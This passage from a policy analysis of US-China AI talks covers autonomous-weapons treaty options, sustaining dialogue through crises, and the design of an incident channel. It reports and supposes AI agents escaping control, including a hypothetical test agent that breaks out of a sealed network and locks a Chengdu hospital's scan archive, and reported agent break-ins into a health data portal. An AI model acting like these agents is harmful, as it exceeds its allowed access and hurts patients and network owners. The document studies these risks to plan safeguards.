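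According to Antena 3, the convention has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did agree on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, but it does not restrict any weapon.

The landmine ban is the best test of the alternative, which is to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. In 1996 the convention's members strengthened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban. The states that accepted wrote the treaty outside the convention, in negotiations where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December 1997, 14 months after Canada's invitation, 122 states signed. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch evidently had such timetables in mind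 in Geneva. She said that states can agree treaties in 15 months and rejected an American suggestion of spending five years on a mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine, which also relays The Guardian.

More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty may also have influenced some states that never joined. The United States, for example, almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines. The treaty does not fully explain this change, since the United States had already suspended exports in 1992, five years before the signing.

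The treaty banning anti-personnel mines has held up worst where the mines are most useful militarily. Russia, which never joined, has laid them across Ukraine. Ukraine is a member, but the United States agreed to supply it with anti-personnel mines in 2024, and in 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left the treaty by early 2026, citing the threat from Russia. They had accepted the ban when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. If they joined a ban on autonomous weapons, they would be giving up those weapons while already under threat from Russia, which already uses autonomous drones.

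Autonomous weapons would also be harder to ban than mines. Members of the landmine treaty can blow up their mines in front of witnesses, but they could not prove in the same way that they had deleted a program. Rich armies could do most of what mines did by other means, whereas many officers expect autonomy to decide future battles. A treaty without the United States also could not easily control the chips that an American company sells for civilian use, such as the one found in Zaporizhzhia.

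These differences weaken the case for a treaty without the military powers, but there is still a case for one. Such a treaty could give engineers and military lawyers a definite standard, which the Geneva text now lacks. Members could refuse to buy weapons that attack people without human approval, so manufacturers that wanted to sell to them would have to offer something else. The treaty would probably do little to restrain Russia during the present war.

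States can seek consensus first and turn to a majority vote if that fails. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China and Russia abstained. China joined seven years later, but Russia never has, and the United States signed without ratifying. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could likewise spend the next two years in Geneva writing the most precise text they can, with Russian and American objections on record, and put it to a vote in the General Assembly if either country blocks it in 2028.

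## Keeping talks going through crises and after governments join

The weapons talks in Geneva resume even after a bad session because they are held under a treaty and follow a set calendar. Talks between American and Chinese officials have had much less formal structure, and the two governments have repeatedly broken off useful talks over unrelated disputes.

### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

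Kimmel cites three episodes that disrupted contacts between the United States and China as warnings for the AI dialogue. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed a targeting error, but China did not accept this and suspended military exchanges and talks on arms control and human rights. In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days, and the Pentagon cut back military contacts. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change.

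Beijing suspended climate talks over Taiwan, although the two issues were unrelated. It probably chose those talks partly because the Biden administration cared about climate change. An AI incident channel that Washington visibly wants would be just as convenient to suspend.

Suspended talks can resume. Climate talks resumed within months, though senior military contacts did not resume until the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023. China suspended cooperation on drugs and on returning illegal immigrants in 2022, but in November 2026 Xi told Trump that both had produced good results, according to Global Times. Governments can also still address a subject after its usual talks stop. In July 2024 China halted arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but four months later Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

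The unanswered call of February 2023 was a different kind of failure, because the channel existed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a crisis line. The Chinese military did not connect him. China's defence ministry later said the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. Austin wanted to talk because relations were bad, whereas the ministry treated better relations as a condition for talking. Americans can behave in the same way, as Secretary of State Antony Blinken did when he postponed a visit to Beijing after the balloon appeared.

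The hotline between Washington and Moscow suggests a partial remedy. Its operators exchange test messages around the clock, so they don't need a political decision to receive a message. An AI channel that begins with technicians who are in touch every week would be harder to ignore than a line that two ministers use only in emergencies.

The 2015 cyber agreement failed for another reason. Its ban on stealing trade secrets depended on intent, so to prove a breach, the United States had to show who the hackers worked for and why they had stolen something. It is hard to tell how much the agreement achieved. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In 2018 American officials accused China of violating it.

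An agreement on AI could avoid this problem by specifying acts and deadlines, such as a warning within 24 hours. Each government can check whether it received the warning in time without having to settle whether a break-in was deliberate, which governments can argue about for years.

### Money, visas and successors

Unofficial dialogues often continue when official ones stop, because a government can cancel its own meetings without stopping those between scholars. But they also have weaknesses, most of them mundane.

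Funding usually comes from a few foundations, whose priorities change. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. A similar decision could end a dialogue that has only one sponsor, so it is safer to have two or three, with grants lasting several years. The organiser should also keep some money for an extra meeting at short notice, because participants most need to meet during a crisis, when a sponsor's board is most nervous about paying for travel to meet the adversary.

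Travelling to meetings can also put participants at risk. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, shortly after Canada had arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. It held him for almost three years. A Chinese law in force since July 2023 widened the definition of espionage to cover more documents and data, which makes a visitor's notes riskier. Chinese scholars have had trouble entering the United States. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the FBI had been behind the cancellation of visas for some Chinese specialists on the country. Meeting in a third country reduces these risks, as does telling both governments about the meeting in advance, though this gives each of them a chance to object. Video calls need no visas, but few people will speak frankly when they don't know who is recording.

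The ageing of participants is a slower threat to talks. Henry Kissinger met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, aged 100, and died that November. Nobody could inherit his access. An organiser who relies on a famous former official should have a younger colleague in the room from the start, preferably the one who drafts the papers and writes to the other side between meetings. Talks on AI also need new people because someone who left government in 2020 never dealt with models like today's in office.

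Fixed dates also help, because a scheduled meeting goes ahead unless a government decides to cancel it. Talks without a date can stall while governments argue about when and how to hold them, as the official talks promised in May 2026 did. Disputes over scope and timing delayed them until the governments added AI to their trade talks, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the South Korean journalist 최 in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*.

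That solution means trade disputes could now disrupt the AI talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the possible tests of the truce. So far the two governments have kept the subjects apart reasonably well. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip export controls were not on the agenda in September, according to Wang Zhiyuan's essay on the Chinese site Huxiu. Chinese officials also came to New York less than two weeks after Washington had accused Chinese companies of copying American models. In November the head of the chip company Nvidia lost his job over a spying scandal days before the Shenzhen summit, and the leaders met anyway. China called the accusations groundless. These cases are encouraging, but both governments wanted the summits to go ahead, and no AI dialogue has yet had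 to survive a crisis like those of 1999 or 2022.

Written products should be modest for the same reason. A two-page list of definitions remains usable after relations worsen, and no minister has to disown it, whereas a joint plan for governing AI would give critics in both countries something to attack.

### Who knows and who decides

Once officials take over the talks, they need colleagues who understand the technology and can act on what they learn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has put this expertise and authority in one place, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap".

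| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks | Members of the national safety association, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Clearing models for release | No agency; early access is voluntary | The Cyberspace Administration, through security assessments and registration |
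| Judging threats | The National Security Agency and other intelligence and cyber agencies | The ministries of state security and public security; the armed forces |
| Negotiating | The Treasury, with the trade representative and the State Department | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with the commerce and foreign ministries |
| Reaching the leader | Treasury Secretary Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

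CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, and five leading companies have agreed to let it evaluate theirs. But it cannot stop a release, and its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Bessent has the president's confidence and a mandate to negotiate, but he has only a small staff and his department has little background in AI. According to Guancha, a Chinese news site, an American official told Axios that Bessent's role made sense because he and Greer already handled China.

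China's gap is different. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, which no American agency can do, but it has mostly used that power to control content. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but cannot give orders to the security services or the economic planners. Asia Society adds that the people with the most power over AI may never meet an American negotiator. A Chinese diplomat could therefore agree in good faith to something that no ministry at home will carry out.

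Asia Society also blames this gap for the end of the Geneva channel after 2024, saying that generalists ran the channel on both sides. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, describe the American delegation as technical. A simpler explanation is that the new administration did not want the talks. Even so, stronger institutions might have kept some contact going, since career staff stay when political appointees leave. Both leaders of the American delegation held posts that depended on the administration.

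The two sides should match people by function, pairing a tester from CAISI with someone who tests models, and a security official with someone who can speak to the security ministries. Finding the tester's counterpart is awkward because the Chinese association is a network that does no testing itself. One member that does, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist. American officials have had little serious contact with China's AI safety specialists, according to Asia Society. The organisers of unofficial dialogues already know most of these specialists and could introduce them.

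### What the incident channel needs

Paul Triolo, the analyst who suggested a crisis mechanism in July, told VOA the requirements in roughly the order governments would have to meet them.

Companies must first be required to report incidents to their own government, because Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escaped agent it has not heard about. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but to the state's emergency office, and normally within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 set much shorter deadlines, including one hour for operators of critical infrastructure, but they mainly cover the networks that suffer an incident. A developer whose agent damages somebody else's network abroad could fall outside both kinds of rule.

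The governments then need a threshold for reporting incidents. According to Wang, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI slipping out of control in July 2026. If governments had to report every such case, they would make about ten calls a day, and the people answering would soon stop paying attention. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, while Triolo suggests reporting any case in which an agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Triolo's threshold would catch trouble earlier but produce more calls.

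Another advantage of a threshold based on effects is that anyone can observe the effects, such as a hospital losing its records. The June executive order, by contrast, provides for a secret benchmark to decide which American models have dangerous cyber capabilities, and Washington can hardly give Beijing a threshold that it will not show to American companies.

Some dangerous incidents would not involve a runaway system. Wang relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a planned boarding when a senior analyst had it called off. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, the mistake came closer to causing an armed clash than any known escape by an AI system, but a rule about agents breaking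 into networks would not cover it. The United States would also have been reluctant to disclose it. The military crisis line, which the two governments promised in September to improve, may be the better channel for such cases.

Triolo also wants dedicated technical staff, either in the existing safety institutions or in new bodies. Just before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

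Finally, Triolo thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A company will report less if its description of a fault reaches a competitor, a prosecutor or a newspaper. American law may also limit what companies can share. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so an engineer might need permission before explaining such a model's behaviour to a Chinese counterpart. Lawyers should settle this in advance, since they won't be able to during an emergency.

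### A hospital at three in the morning

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking skills in what its engineers believe is a sealed network. A setting is wrong. The agent reaches the internet, finds a weakly protected hospital in Chengdu and locks its archive of scans. It is three o'clock on a Saturday morning in Chengdu and eleven on Friday morning in San Francisco. If the channel worked well, the next two hours might go like this, in Chengdu time:

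1. **03:00.** Doctors lose access to the scans. The hospital reports the failure within the hour, and Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States. It could be the work of criminals or of American intelligence.
2. **03:40.** A monitoring program in San Francisco flags unusual traffic. Engineers stop the test, save the logs and find the hospital's address in them.
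3. **04:10.** The company calls the American contact point, because the law requires it to do so at once.
4. **04:30.** The duty officer compares the case with the threshold. A foreign hospital has lost an essential service, which is enough. The officer does not wait to find out why the agent did it.
5. **04:50.** The officer calls the desk in Beijing, gives the times and the servers, explains how to unlock the archive, and promises another call in an hour.

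The Chinese officer now has to decide whether to believe this. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, notes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The American officer can help by listing every server the agent used, including some the Chinese had not found, and the exact minute the traffic stopped. The hospital can check both against its own records. This is not proof, because a spy agency caught in the act could tell the same story, but the agency would have to give up every server on the list and help repair the damage.

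The officer should leave out the model's instructions and the design of the test, which the hospital does not need. It is harder to decide whether to disclose the flaw that let the agent in. The hospital needs to know about the flaw to repair it, but Chinese intelligence would learn of it too, and American hospitals may run the same software. The two governments could agree beforehand to tell the software's maker at the same time as the victim.

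The two desks can handle most such cases. Ministers would need to know if patients died or the agent was still spreading. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the leaders themselves should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The plan works less well if an unknown person is running a downloaded open-weight model at home, because no company would be watching and nobody could stop the agent centrally. The government that noticed the attack would have to use the channel to ask for help without knowing whether the other side had any relevant information. Bessent expected the talks to cover open models as well as closed ones, and this is one reason they should.

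### What unofficial talks can do next to official ones

Unofficial experts can rehearse cases like the one in Chengdu before officials are willing to, because no government fails in public if the exercise goes badly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, complained to VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. A group of former officers and engineers can write such scenarios, act them out and tell both governments where the procedure failed.

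Unofficial talks can also supply people. Just after the Geneva meeting, Xu and Sun (2024) argued in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that such talks still mattered and needed more scientists and people from industry. They suggested joint work on narrow technical problems such as deepfakes and algorithmic bias. Unofficial talks also suit harder subjects. If the official agenda begins with cyberattacks and biological weapons, experts can work on AI systems that improve themselves, a subject officials may not reach for years.

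최 reports that the governments have considered a permanent AI body with seats for researchers and industry. The body would bring in badly needed knowledge, but it should not replace independent dialogues. Its members would probably need official approval, and if a government suspended the body, their discussions there would stop too. Some meetings should stay outside the body so that they can continue if official talks stop.

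Broader semi-official meetings mainly help the relationship as a whole. A week before the Shenzhen summit, American party and business figures met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing, according to UA.News' *China and US hold dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026). The published account is about stable relations and does not mention AI. Such a meeting may help an AI dialogue survive a crisis, but its participants will not draft a notification form.

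### Talking in order to delay

Americans worry that China negotiates to gain time, and Kimmel acknowledges that this worry applies to both countries. Either government may want a line for a summit document, a reputation for responsibility, or an excuse to delay binding rules.

Delay does harm only if the talks stop somebody from doing something useful. So far they have not stopped Washington from restricting chips, since it announced new curbs three days before the leaders met. They are more likely to delay domestic rules. An American administration that dislikes regulation could tell Congress that it is already dealing with the danger through talks with Beijing, and a Chinese ministry could postpone compulsory tests until the Americans agree to the same ones. Domestic rules should therefore never wait for the dialogue.

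A government that only wants to look responsible can still be useful, because others can hold it to what it has publicly endorsed. If it has praised an incident channel, ignoring a call on that channel would be embarrassing, though only slightly if nobody outside learns of the call. It also helps if neither side makes concessions just to get the other to attend, because a stalling partner then gains little from the meetings except publicity.

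Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that September's results were already close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, slow progress would reflect real limits rather than bad faith. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart from what officials say, and can learn more from what they do.

| Subject | Progress | Stalling | Position in late November 2026 |
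|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Both publish the same definition of an incident | Each uses its own words in its own summary | The White House says the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence"; China's text says "AI" |
| Contacts | Named offices, with deputies and working hours | A promise to appoint someone later | No office named in public |
| Drills | Regular test messages and a yearly exercise | A channel that nobody has tried | No drill reported |
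| Domestic rules | Companies must report serious incidents quickly | Voluntary reporting, or a duty that waits for the other country | Early access to American frontier models is voluntary |
| Meetings | The same specialists return with finished work | New delegations start again; the only result is another date | Officials prepared a round for 27 November; no public result |

Two months is a short time to build such a channel, so the last column does not yet prove that anyone is stalling. An incident will be a better test. OpenAI agents have already broken into a health data portal in Australia, and a similar break-in could easily happen in China. If one becomes public and neither government will say whether it used the channel, outsiders should assume the channel is not working. The governments could avoid that conclusion without revealing secrets by publishing each year how many messages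 they exchanged and how long the replies took.
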